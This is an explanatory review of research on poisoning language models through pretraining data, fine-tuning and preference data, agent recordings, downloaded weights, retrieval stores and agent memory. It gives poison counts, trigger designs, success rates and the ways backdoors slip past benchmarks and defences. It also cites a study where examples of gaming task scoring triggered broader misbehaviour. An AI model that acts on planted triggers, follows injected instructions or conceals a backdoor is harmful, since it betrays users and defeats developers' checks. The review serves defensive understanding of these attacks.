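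Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the study's finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content." It is unclear whether this increase is in percentage points or relative. If 10% of an unpoisoned model's answers were harmful (an invented figure), the poisoned model's share would be 14.8% on the first reading and just under 10.5% on the second. The review article *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* adds that the harmful answers came in response to adversarial prompts and that scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

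TechSpot reports that the poisoned models gave more harmful answers even on medical subjects that the false articles had not covered. It also reports that more than 7% of answers at the 0.001% poisoning rate contained incorrect information, though an unpoisoned model would presumably have made some of those mistakes too.

The same researchers estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a Meta model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate. They kept the poison rate constant at 0.001%, which is 20 million of the 2 trillion tokens, or 40,000 articles of 500 tokens each. If success depends on the number of poisoned articles rather than their share of the training data, as it did for gibberish, 2,000 articles might be enough.

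False claims may behave differently from backdoors. Clean text almost never contains a backdoor's rare trigger, but it contains many accurate statements about vaccines, which compete with the false ones, and a bigger dataset contains more accurate ones.

Yet the best available comparison suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* measured how far planted text pushed models towards one company over a rival, also without a trigger. It trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter and set the poison as a share of the training data, so a larger model saw more poison at the same rate. We can therefore compare models of different sizes that saw similar amounts of poison. The shifts below are in percentage points, relative to an unpoisoned model of the same size.

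| Parameters | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens (approx.) | Shift after pretraining | Shift after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |

After pretraining, models that had seen similar amounts of poison had shifted by similar amounts, even though their poison rates differed tenfold. The two models poisoned at the same 0.01% rate shifted by 9.5 and 17.6 points. Models of other sizes fit the pattern less well. About 520,000 poisoned tokens shifted a model with 1.3 billion parameters by 11.2 points, while 600,000 shifted one with 150 million by 16.0. Overall, though, the amount of poison predicts the shift much better than the rate does. If medical claims work the same way, which nobody seems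 to have tested directly, 40,000 articles is an overestimate for Llama 2.

The rate may matter more when the attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share of the training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. Writing ε for the poison rate and Δ for the relative rise in perplexity, they found that the damage roughly followed a power law:

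Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here C and a are numbers fitted to the results. Simple theory predicts that a should be 2, so doubling the poison rate would quadruple the damage. This is because a small amount of poison moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to ε. If the clean model was at its best possible setting, the damage from a small move in any direction grows with the square of the distance.

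The measured exponent was not a whole number, but smooth theory of this kind can produce only whole numbers. Halder and colleagues propose that rare but informative examples explain the mismatch. A model that gives more weight to such examples learns more from clean data but is also more influenced by poison, and the best balance depends on the poison rate. They prove that this tradeoff produces fractional exponents in a simplified mathematical model, and offer it as a hypothesis for real language models.

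### Are larger models easier to poison?

Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning gets easier as models grow, mostly because attackers have more opportunity. A bigger training set draws on more pages that an attacker could reach, while the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same. This would be true even if large and small models learned from poison equally well. Hu and colleagues make a different claim, warning that further scaling may make models more vulnerable.

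Their results suggest that the models did learn about equally well. The researchers kept the number of poisoned documents constant and increased the clean data with model size. With 500 poisoned documents, models of all four sizes ended up producing similar amounts of gibberish. With 250, the smallest model was affected latest and least, but the other three showed no steady trend with size. Larger models might have learned faster from each poisoned document while the extra clean text offset this, but the runs with half and double the data show little sign that clean text had much effect.

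Hu and colleagues did find an increase with model size. They trained every model on the same data, so the poison count and rate were constant. The three largest agents all did worse than any smaller one when the trigger was a file path, but results for neighbouring sizes overlapped when it was a rare string. Using the same data also meant that the smallest model had about 167 training tokens per parameter and the largest had 25, which might affect how well a backdoor survives.

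The trend disappeared when the amount of data grew with the model. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the command appeared at least once on 0.6% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. The 20.8% is more than twice the best result from any 1.7-billion-parameter agent in the main experiment, which used ten times as many poisoned documents. Each figure comes from a single training run, and random seeds made a large difference elsewhere, so the three figures can't show a trend in either direction.

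In the company-preference experiment, at a poison rate of 0.001%, the shift after pretraining grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The largest model was also trained on 20 times as much poison, so this increase doesn't show that larger models are more vulnerable. Where the amounts of poison were similar, as in the table above, size made little difference after pretraining, and the larger model kept less of the bias after clean fine-tuning.

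For general damage, Halder and colleagues found that both C and the exponent a increased with model size. A higher C means more damage, but a higher a means less because the poison rate ε is below 1, especially when ε is tiny. Larger models could therefore be damaged more than smaller ones at high poison rates and less at very low ones.

Being larger doesn't reliably protect a model from poisoning, but the evidence that it makes a model more vulnerable comes mainly from tests of one planted command in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Even the 13-billion-parameter models in the gibberish experiment had only about one-thirtieth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024.

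## How does poisoned fine-tuning data change a model?

Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and uses far less data, so a small number of poisoned examples makes up a larger share of what the model learns from, and less clean training follows. Experiments have planted reliable backdoors at this stage with about 100 examples. By contrast, someone who poisons the web has to get text past crawlers and filters, and its effect has to survive all the training that follows. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 pretraining documents to plant a command this way. When they tested their largest agent 32 times on each prompt containing the file-path trigger, it issued the command at least once for roughly 92% of the prompts.

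### Other people's data and models

An organisation that fine-tunes a model rarely produces everything it uses. It may pay contractors to write examples, download a public dataset, start from a model that a stranger has modified, or train on recordings of an AI agent at work. An attacker can use any of these to compromise the model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds to this list the prompt templates and software packages that developers use to build agents.

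Downloaded models are especially hard to vouch for. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted over 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site. The word means that someone has altered the model so that it no longer refuses requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some have millions of downloads. Their parameters all differ from the originals', so comparing the files would only show a user that the model has been changed, which is already clear from its name.

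*This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that a security researcher poisoned an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, in about an hour for under $100. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies the researcher as Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. A French report on the test, *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, warns that backdoors of this kind can run code remotely or steal confidential data. An attacker would still have to persuade somebody to use the model.

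Someone who distributes a whole model can plant a backdoor in it without poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could do this to a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up the network. The technique, called Lazarus, needs no retraining, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). This is model poisoning rather than data poisoning, but people who download the model face the same problem, and they can't treat a clean training dataset as proof that the model is clean.

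### A few dozen examples

Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, as it did in pretraining. They tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model that already refuses harmful requests, comply whenever a request ended with a trigger. Their datasets contained ordinary requests with helpful answers, harmful requests without the trigger with refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger with harmful answers. Only the triggered examples were poison, and each dataset had as many refusals as poisoned examples.

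For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate. The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. In one experiment, they taught the model to answer in German after a trigger. The attack's success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

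GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so the researchers couldn't tell why.

Dataset size did have a slight effect. Souly and colleagues fitted this equation to the Llama results:

Attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p)

Here n is the number of examples in the dataset and p is the number of poisoned ones. With 20 poisoned examples, the equation gives a success rate of about 61% for a dataset of 1,000 and 49% for one of 100,000. Adding four more poisoned examples to the larger dataset raises its rate to about 63%, slightly above the rate for the smaller dataset with 20. The researchers warn that other equations could fit the same results, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

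The training settings made a bigger difference. The learning rate controls how far each batch of examples moves the model's parameters. When the researchers cut the rate by a factor of 16 in the German experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 90 poisoned examples instead of 20 to pass 80%. The order of the data also mattered. Poison worked best when it was scattered at random, which is what happens when developers shuffle their data, as they commonly do. When the researchers put it all at the end, 100 examples worked but 20 did not, and even larger numbers failed if the learning rate shrank towards zero as training finished. When they put it at the beginning, the clean training that followed mostly removed its effect.

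Ordinary tests gave little warning. One Llama model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger and refused all of those that didn't. With a similar but wrong trigger it still refused 93%. The researchers also gave it 100 questions from each of three standard benchmarks, two on school science and one on everyday physical reasoning:

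| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science) | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC Challenge (harder science) | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 76% | 58% | 69% |

Both models scored lower after fine-tuning, partly because the new data contained no multiple-choice questions and the models got worse at answering with a letter. Perhaps because its training data was more varied, the poisoned model scored higher than the clean one on all three benchmarks, so a team choosing between them by score would have picked the model with the backdoor.

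### Poisoned preferences

Preference tuning may be harder to poison. In 2023 Rando and Tramèr showed that an attacker who supplies some of the raters' comparisons can plant a trigger that makes the model comply with harmful requests of any kind. *Homeopathic Learning* reports that their attack failed when poisoned comparisons made up less than about 5% of the preference data. One possible reason is that the small model that imitates the raters must first learn the attacker's preference, and the main model must then learn it from the small one.

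The 5% figure may not apply to datasets of other sizes. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of poisoning in post-training, including the one that produced this figure, did not test how success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data. If success depends on the number of poisoned comparisons rather than their share, as it did for supervised fine-tuning, the necessary share would be lower in a larger dataset.

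### Three ways into an agent's training

Agents learn from recordings of work, in which each step shows what the agent saw and what it did next. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three places where an attacker could interfere: the dataset of recordings, the environment in which a developer makes the recordings, and the model the developer starts from. They used two benchmarks, one with simulated customer-service jobs and one with tasks on simulated websites. Every attack aimed to make the agent send private information, such as the user's details or goal, to an outside server, and it succeeded on a task if the agent did so.

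| Where the attacker interferes | Customer service | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 97.1% with 100 poisoned examples | 99.1% with 454 poisoned examples |
| Recording environment | 100% with 200 poisoned examples | 91.7% with 1,242 poisoned examples |
| Starting model | Over 90% after clean fine-tuning | 100% after clean fine-tuning |

For the dataset attack, the researchers mixed poisoned recordings into about 4,000 clean ones from customer-service jobs. The effect appeared suddenly. Forty poisoned examples had no effect, and with 80 the attack succeeded 1% of the time, but with 100 it succeeded 97% of the time. On the web tasks, where the clean dataset had 45,000 examples, they found no effect with fewer than 225 poisoned examples. A defender who finds a few dozen poisoned examples therefore can't tell whether the model is compromised without testing it.

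With 200 poisoned customer-service examples, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 3-billion-parameter model and 99.7% of the time on the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. This comparison can't show whether the two largest models were more vulnerable than the 7-billion-parameter one, because all three rates were close to the maximum.

The choice of trigger mattered more. On the web tasks, with poison making up 5% of the data, a trigger made of ordinary text hidden in the page worked 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a string of random-looking codes of the same length. Hu and colleagues saw a similar gap in pretraining, where an ordinary file path worked far better than rare characters. Raising the poison rate to 25% lifted the random trigger's success to 59.0%, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 21.6% to 11.4%. An attacker who raises the poison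 rate to make an odd trigger work may therefore damage the model enough for somebody to notice.

The attack on the recording environment needs no access to the dataset. Developers often have a strong "teacher" model carry out tasks and train a cheaper "student" model on recordings of its work. Boisvert and colleagues placed a prompt injection in a tool's output or a web page that the teacher would read. When the teacher followed the injected instructions instead of the user's, the recording included that behavior, and the student learned to copy it. In the web version, other AI models labelled each recording with a goal and discarded those that seemed poor, but enough poisoned recordings remained for the attack to work.

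The trigger in this test was the injected instruction itself, which the student sometimes obeyed even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made the injection much more reliable, raising the rate at which the student obeyed it from 17% to 100% in customer-service tasks and from 41% to 91.7% in web tasks. It is less certain how much of the increase in web tasks came from the poison. The student's completion rate on those tasks also rose, from 0.6% to 16.3%, and an agent that is better at using websites may also be better at carrying out an attacker's instructions. A student trained on clean recordings would have been a fairer comparison.

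On the customer-service jobs, the student's task success rose from 22.6% to 43.8% after training on the poisoned recordings. That improvement would reassure the developer. But the recordings contained the attacker's additions as well as useful training, and the usual performance figures measured only the effect of the useful training.

In the last of the three attacks, the developer downloads a model that already has a backdoor and trains it further on clean data. To imitate this, the researchers first trained models on datasets that were 50% poisoned for customer service and 25% poisoned for web tasks. The customer-service backdoor remained more than 90% effective after further training on up to 5,000 clean examples of airline jobs and general tool use. The web backdoor remained 100% effective even though the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data. These poisoning rates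 are much higher than a dataset contributor could normally achieve, but realistic for somebody who controls the whole model. The results don't show that a backdoor planted with 100 examples would be as persistent.

### Coding agents

Coding agents are attractive targets because they can run commands on their users' computers. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft's Defender research group and AI Red Team, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead such agents to run an attacker's code. Boisvert and colleagues had already used both methods against agents that handle customer service and browse the web.

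A model can learn to issue an attacker's command without the attack working, because the command may be malformed or fail. *Kerkoporta* (2026) tests backdoored models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi, three programs for running coding agents, and measures how often a model issues the planted command separately from whether the attack works. For an incident responder, a failed command is still good evidence of a backdoor.

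*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, describes a backdoor that is triggered when a file comes from a particular software project. A developer would set it off by asking for help with that project, but testing the model on other code would not reveal it. AISLE also cites a 2025 study in which researchers planted a working backdoor in a code model with about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000, or 0.004%.

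Clean training can strengthen a backdoor if the planted behaviour helps the model succeed. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) studies poisoned examples that teach a model to forward the user's request to an attacker's server and use the reply in its answer. If the replies are good, they improve the model's performance on its training tasks, so ordinary reinforcement learning rewards it for leaking requests. This happens only if the trigger appears in those tasks. Reinforcement learning did not reward the file-path backdoor planted by Hu and colleagues in this way, and the backdoor's success rate hardly changed during training.

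### When clean data makes poison stronger

In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, clean data did little to weaken the poison. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which the poison hardly worked until the researchers added clean data. The accompanying paper, *Homeopathic Learning*, gives the details.

Their main experiment relied on the fact that a language model can pass on a habit through seemingly unrelated data, provided the model learning from that data started out as an identical copy. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. They also collected up to 100,000 lists that the same model wrote for other users without the German instruction.

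Another copy of Qwen3-8B, trained only on Michael's 5,000 lists, never answered in German. When 100,000 clean lists were added to the training data, the model answered in German to 72.0% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none of those that didn't. Training on Michael's lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the difference. Using 20 times as many of Michael's lists, without clean ones, raised the rate to at most 4.0%.

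The effect doesn't depend on identical copies. It also appeared in other experiments, including one with a small image classifier:

| What the trained model did when the trigger was present | Poison alone | With contrasting clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in German, after training on number lists | 0% | 72.0% |
| Wrote as if in the 19th century, after training on outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
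| Gave harmful or hostile answers, after training on examples of cheating at tasks | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Read other digits as a 7, after training on mislabelled images | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The cheating experiment is the most worrying of these, although its effect was the smallest. Its poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming how its work was scored, after an instruction to do so. Developers sometimes add such instructions hoping the model will learn to misbehave only when asked. Here the instruction became a trigger for much broader misbehaviour. Each dataset had 970 examples. The one that was 20% poisoned, with about 194 poisoned examples, did more harm than the fully poisoned one. Under a normal instruction, the model trained on this mixture gave bad answers only 4.5% of the time.

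Clarke and colleagues explain the effect by pointing out that the name and the task of continuing numbers always appear together in Michael's lists, so the model could link the German habit to either one. In training, the model tends to link it to the task, which makes up much more of each example than the name does. The habit then stays hidden when someone asks an ordinary question about something else, because the question doesn't involve that task. The clean lists show the same task without the habit, so the model learns to link the habit to the name instead.

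They turn this into a simple statistical model that predicts L, the share of the habit that appears when an ordinary question contains the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

P is the number of poisoned examples and C the number of clean ones. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 5,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 63%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%. Unrelated clean data has a q of 0 and leaves L at 3%. With only 100 poisoned examples, L can't exceed about 6%, however much clean data there is.

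The experiments followed the same general pattern. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the German answers, and so did replacing the clean number lists with general instructions. In the cheating experiment, the rate of bad answers rose to only 9.7% with general instructions, compared with 15.7% with clean examples of the same kinds of task. About 500 of Michael's lists among 100,000 clean ones were enough for Qwen3-8B to begin learning the habit. But the formula can't explain why a second model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

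Other fine-tuning experiments may have missed the effect because they included contrasting examples from the start. Souly and colleagues paired every poisoned request with an example in which the model refuses a harmful request that lacks the trigger. In their web dataset, Boisvert and colleagues kept the clean original of every page they poisoned. Neither group tested the poison without these counterparts, so the counts of 100 or so examples may depend on them. An attacker could also supply the contrasting examples, which would look harmless because they contain no poison.

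Clarke and colleagues used small models and datasets built for the purpose, so it isn't known how often this happens by accident or in larger systems. But their results undermine the natural precaution of fine-tuning a test model on a new supplier's data before adding that data to the rest. The test model might behave perfectly, and the developer's own clean examples could supply the contrast the backdoor needed once the data was combined.

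## How does poisoning of retrieved documents and agent memory work?

Poisoning a document store or an agent's memory changes the text a model is given while it runs, whereas poisoning fine-tuning data changes the model itself. To affect an answer, the planted text must be among the handful of passages the system gives the model for that question, out of a store that may hold millions.

### How retrieval ranks passages

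In retrieval-augmented generation, a small model called a retriever converts passages and questions into lists of numbers, or vectors. The system scores every passage by how similar its vector is to the question's, and gives the k highest-scoring ones to the language model. In many experiments, k is 5.

A common score is cosine similarity:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The system computes their dot product, q · d, by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are the vectors' lengths. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (3, 4) and a passage is (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A passage at (5, 0) scores 15/25, or 0.60, and ranks lower.

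Some systems skip the division and rank by the dot product alone. A passage at (8, 6) points in the same direction as one at (4, 3) and has the same cosine similarity to the question, but its dot product is twice as large. An attacker can therefore also raise a passage's score by making its vector longer. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found dot-product ranking easier to attack, particularly for someone who has the retriever's parameters.

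Suppose a customer asks how long the warranty on a pump lasts. The right answer is two years, and an attacker has added three passages that say ten. With k = 5 and invented scores, the ranking changes like this:

| Passage | Warranty it gives | Similarity | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted passage A | Ten years | 0.91 | – | 1 |
| Planted passage B | Ten years | 0.89 | – | 2 |
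| Planted passage C | Ten years | 0.86 | – | 3 |
| Product page | Two years | 0.84 | 1 | 4 |
| Service manual | Two years | 0.79 | 2 | 5 |
| Warranty terms | Two years | 0.75 | 3 | 6 |
| Price list | None | 0.66 | 4 | 7 |
| Installation guide | None | 0.61 | 5 | 8 |

Before the attack, the model read three passages with the right answer and none with a wrong one. Afterwards it read three wrong passages and two right ones, and the warranty terms were no longer among them. Adding a million passages about other products would make no difference, because they would all rank below these five.

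### What a planted passage has to do

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions for an attack like this. The system must retrieve the planted passage for the target question, and the passage must lead the model to give the attacker's answer. They compared their attack with others that met only one of the conditions, using five planted passages per question and k = 5:

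| Planted text | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the question but contains no answer | 100% | 3% |
| Supports the false answer but isn't written to match the question | 48% | 69% |
| Does both (PoisonedRAG) | 96% | 97% |

These results come from Natural Questions, one of three standard sets of factual questions in the study. Its store held about 2.7 million passages, so five planted ones made up roughly 0.0002% of it. The stores for the other two sets, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, held 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages. With Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the attack succeeded on 97% of the 100 target questions from Natural Questions, 99% of the 100 from HotpotQA and 91% of the 100 from MS MARCO. The success rate was at least 88% across all eight language models tested.

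The attacker in these tests could not read the store or send questions to the retriever or the language model. They needed to get five passages into the store and know what question to target, though not its exact wording. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions, the attack still succeeded 87%, 93% and 79% of the time. It succeeded less often against an agent that searched in several steps (72%, 58% and 52%).

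The poison had almost no effect on other questions. In a test of 1,000 of them, the system retrieved planted passages for 0.3%, and no answers changed, so a general quality check would have found nothing wrong.

### Do laboratory document stores flatter the attacker?

The size of the store does not matter much. Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on a store of 21 million passages from all of English Wikipedia, up from a few million, and it succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions.

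A better objection is that the test stores contain too few correct passages on each question. Zhang and colleagues found that, before any poisoning, most questions in Natural Questions brought up only one passage with the right answer among the top five. They built two larger versions of each store by adding more correct passages, and ran PoisonedRAG again with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers:

| Question set | Original store | Some correct passages added | Many correct passages added |
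|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| MS MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| BoolQ | 65% | 35% | 11% |
| SQuAD | 91% | 21% | 4% |

Even on the original stores, the attack did worse than first reported. The researchers think this is mainly because they used a different language model, as PaLM 2 was no longer available. The much larger drop across each row comes from the added passages, which pushed planted ones out of the top five and gave the model correct evidence that competed with those that remained.

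Simply retrieving more passages is less effective. When Zou and colleagues raised k to 50 on HotpotQA, planted passages made up only about a tenth of those retrieved, but the attack still succeeded 41% of the time. That is about twice the 20% in the table, where planted passages took about half the places. The two tests used different language models, but the attack probably succeeded more often at k = 50 because most of the extra passages were irrelevant to the question.

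Some attacks weakened less. *CorruptRAG*, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), is designed to work with a single planted passage per question, so that passage has to be more persuasive. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, it succeeded on 96% of MS MARCO questions with the original store, 66% with some correct passages added, and 44% with many added.

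So the objection holds for well-documented facts but is weaker for facts that a store records in only one place, such as a supplier's warranty or the bank details on an invoice. The expanded stores are also artificial, since the researchers added correct passages for the exact questions they planned to ask. For an obscure internal fact, the original stores are probably the better guide. Audits of chatbots and Russian propaganda similarly found that false claims appeared mostly where there was little reliable reporting.

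The benchmark also tested settings closer to real use. Attacks were less effective in conversations of several turns, where the system rewrites each question using the earlier turns and so searches for something the attacker didn't anticipate. They were also less effective against systems that retrieve documents only when the model seems to need them.

### One planted passage and newer models

An attacker may be able to edit only one page. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, tested this with five attacks, each limited to one planted passage among the five retrieved. They used only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. The ranges below cover Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO:

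| Model | PoisonedRAG with one passage | Most effective attack on each question set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25–44% | 41–67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40–66% | 91–99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30–46% | 69–91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 35–49% | 48–60% |

These four larger models resisted the attacks better on average than four smaller or cheaper ones, but newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o against PoisonedRAG on every question set. GPT-5.2 was most vulnerable to passages that instructed it to give the false answer, which is prompt injection delivered through a poisoned store. GPT-5.5 was most vulnerable to passages that presented the true answer as out of date. A model can't easily reject such a claim from its own knowledge, because facts change after training, and supplying newer facts is one of the main reasons to use retrieval.

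Models also differed greatly in other comparisons. *RAGStress* (2026) tested five models on multiple-choice questions. All were close to perfect with clean passages, but they varied widely in how well they resisted corrupted ones. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude resisted targeted poisoning markedly better than the nine other models they tested.

The success rates for single passages are probably somewhat too high. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted a success whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply, so a model that wrote "one source says ten years, but the warranty is two" would count as fooled. Zou and colleagues scored answers the same way but checked some by hand, which lowered GPT-4's rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 92%. The error could be larger for models that discuss conflicts between their sources.

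### Defences inside the retrieval step

Several defences try to limit the damage after a planted passage has entered the store. Two of the studies tested the same five defences against PoisonedRAG, using GPT-4o-mini and Natural Questions. The main difference is how many planted passages reached the model. The percentages are attack success rates:

| Defence | How it works | Nearly all five passages planted (Zhang) | At most one passage planted (Zhurekbay) |
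|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% | 49% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before searching | 62% | 48% |
| InstructRAG | Tells the model to read passages sceptically | 57% | 21% |
| AstuteRAG | Has the model compare passages with its own knowledge | 58% | 21% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from separate groups of passages, then combines the answers | 31% | 13% |
| TrustRAG | Groups similar passages and filters out suspicious ones | 5% | 43% |

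TrustRAG was by far the best defence against many planted passages, but did little against a single one. This is probably because its filter detects clusters of similar passages. Passages written to support the same false answer resemble one another and form a cluster, which a single passage can't do. A team that tested TrustRAG only against the original PoisonedRAG attack would greatly overestimate how well it works.

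RobustRAG, introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately, then combines the answers. Suppose it did this by simple vote on the five passages in the pump example. If the attacker had planted only passage A, the correct answer would win three to one, with support from the product page, service manual and warranty terms, and the price list giving no answer. With all three planted passages, the attacker would win three to two. The method can guarantee a correct answer for some questions, but only up to a limited number of planted passages. It also needs several honest passages that answer the question, and many questions in these stores have just one.

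AstuteRAG's results depend heavily on the model. With GPT-5.2, it cut the success rates of all five single-passage attacks to between 4% and 12%, but with GPT-5-mini they remained between 31% and 77%. Even the good results may not carry over to a company's own documents. The test questions are about public facts, which a large model may have learned in training. If the passages are about an unpublished warranty, the model has no independent information to check them against.

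Defences can also make a working system worse. One attack in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues failed on Natural Questions because the system retrieved none of its passages, so the results show roughly how much the defences reduce accuracy when there is no poison to remove. Accuracy was 99% without a defence, 84% with RobustRAG and 82% with TrustRAG. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without each defence, and found that defences sometimes introduced the attacker's answer where the undefended system had not given it. A lower overall attack success rate can hide these new failures. Dahal and Xiong also found that the ranking of defences could change depending on whether an attack counted as successful when the model merely mentioned the false answer or only when it endorsed it.

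Newer defences have performed better, mostly in their designers' own tests. *GuardRAG* (2026) filters passages after retrieval. It cut PoisonedRAG's success rate to 8% on HotpotQA, 0% on Natural Questions and 2% on MS MARCO when tested with GPT-4o, ten retrieved passages and the stronger of two poisoning levels. *ShieldRAG* (2026) drafts an answer from each passage, then runs a second search for evidence about each candidate answer. The second search should help most when the store holds honest passages that the first search missed.

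Another suggested defence combines vector similarity with a keyword score, so that a planted passage has to rank well on both. But an attacker who knows the question can include its words as easily as its meaning. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tests this defence and also an attack designed to beat both scores at once. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), five planted documents per question lowered a combined system's ranking quality from 0.465 to 0.183 in one store and from 0.267 to 0.160 in another, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Both stores were small, so five documents made up 0.10% to 0.14% of the total.

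### Poisoning an agent's memory

Many agents save each finished job as a record of the request and the steps they took. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar records and uses them as examples to follow. A planted record can therefore change what an agent does as well as what it tells the user.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, planted records that an agent would retrieve only when a request contained a particular trigger. In tests, they added 20 poisoned entries to a driving agent's 23,000 stored experiences, 4 to a question-answering agent's 10,000 passages and 2 to a hospital-records agent's 700 past jobs. The paper gives the poison rate as under 0.1%, but 2 in 700 is nearly 0.3%.

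This attacker needs a lot of access, since they must write directly to the store and get the trigger into somebody's request. The researchers also used the retriever's parameters to choose the trigger, but triggers chosen for one retriever often worked on others.

The paper's summary gives an average attack success rate of over 80%, but this measures only how often every record the agent retrieved was poisoned (81.2%). When that happened, the agent chose the attacker's action 59.4% of the time. The final harm, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of all tests, though this figure may include ordinary mistakes. In one version of the hospital agent, retrieving the poisoned records led to the attacker's action only 7.7% of the time, yet the researchers recorded the final harm in 68.9% of tests. That agent handled only 32.8% of requests correctly even without an attack.

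An attacker doesn't always need write access to an agent's memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user gets the agent to write the bad records itself. For example, the attacker asks a hospital agent about one patient and adds a false claim that the patient's data is now in another patient's file. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning, looks up the wrong file and saves the whole exchange. The attacker then asks similar questions with less and less of the added text, while the agent copies the false reasoning from its earlier records. Eventually the memory holds normal-looking questions paired with the wrong patient's data. A doctor who later asks about the first patient may get the second patient's prescriptions.

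On average across six combinations of agent, model and dataset, the agent produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's requests, and 76.8% of victims' later requests triggered it. The attack depends on all users sharing one memory. Dong and colleagues argue that an attacker could get around separate memories by hijacking an account, but that is much harder than asking questions.

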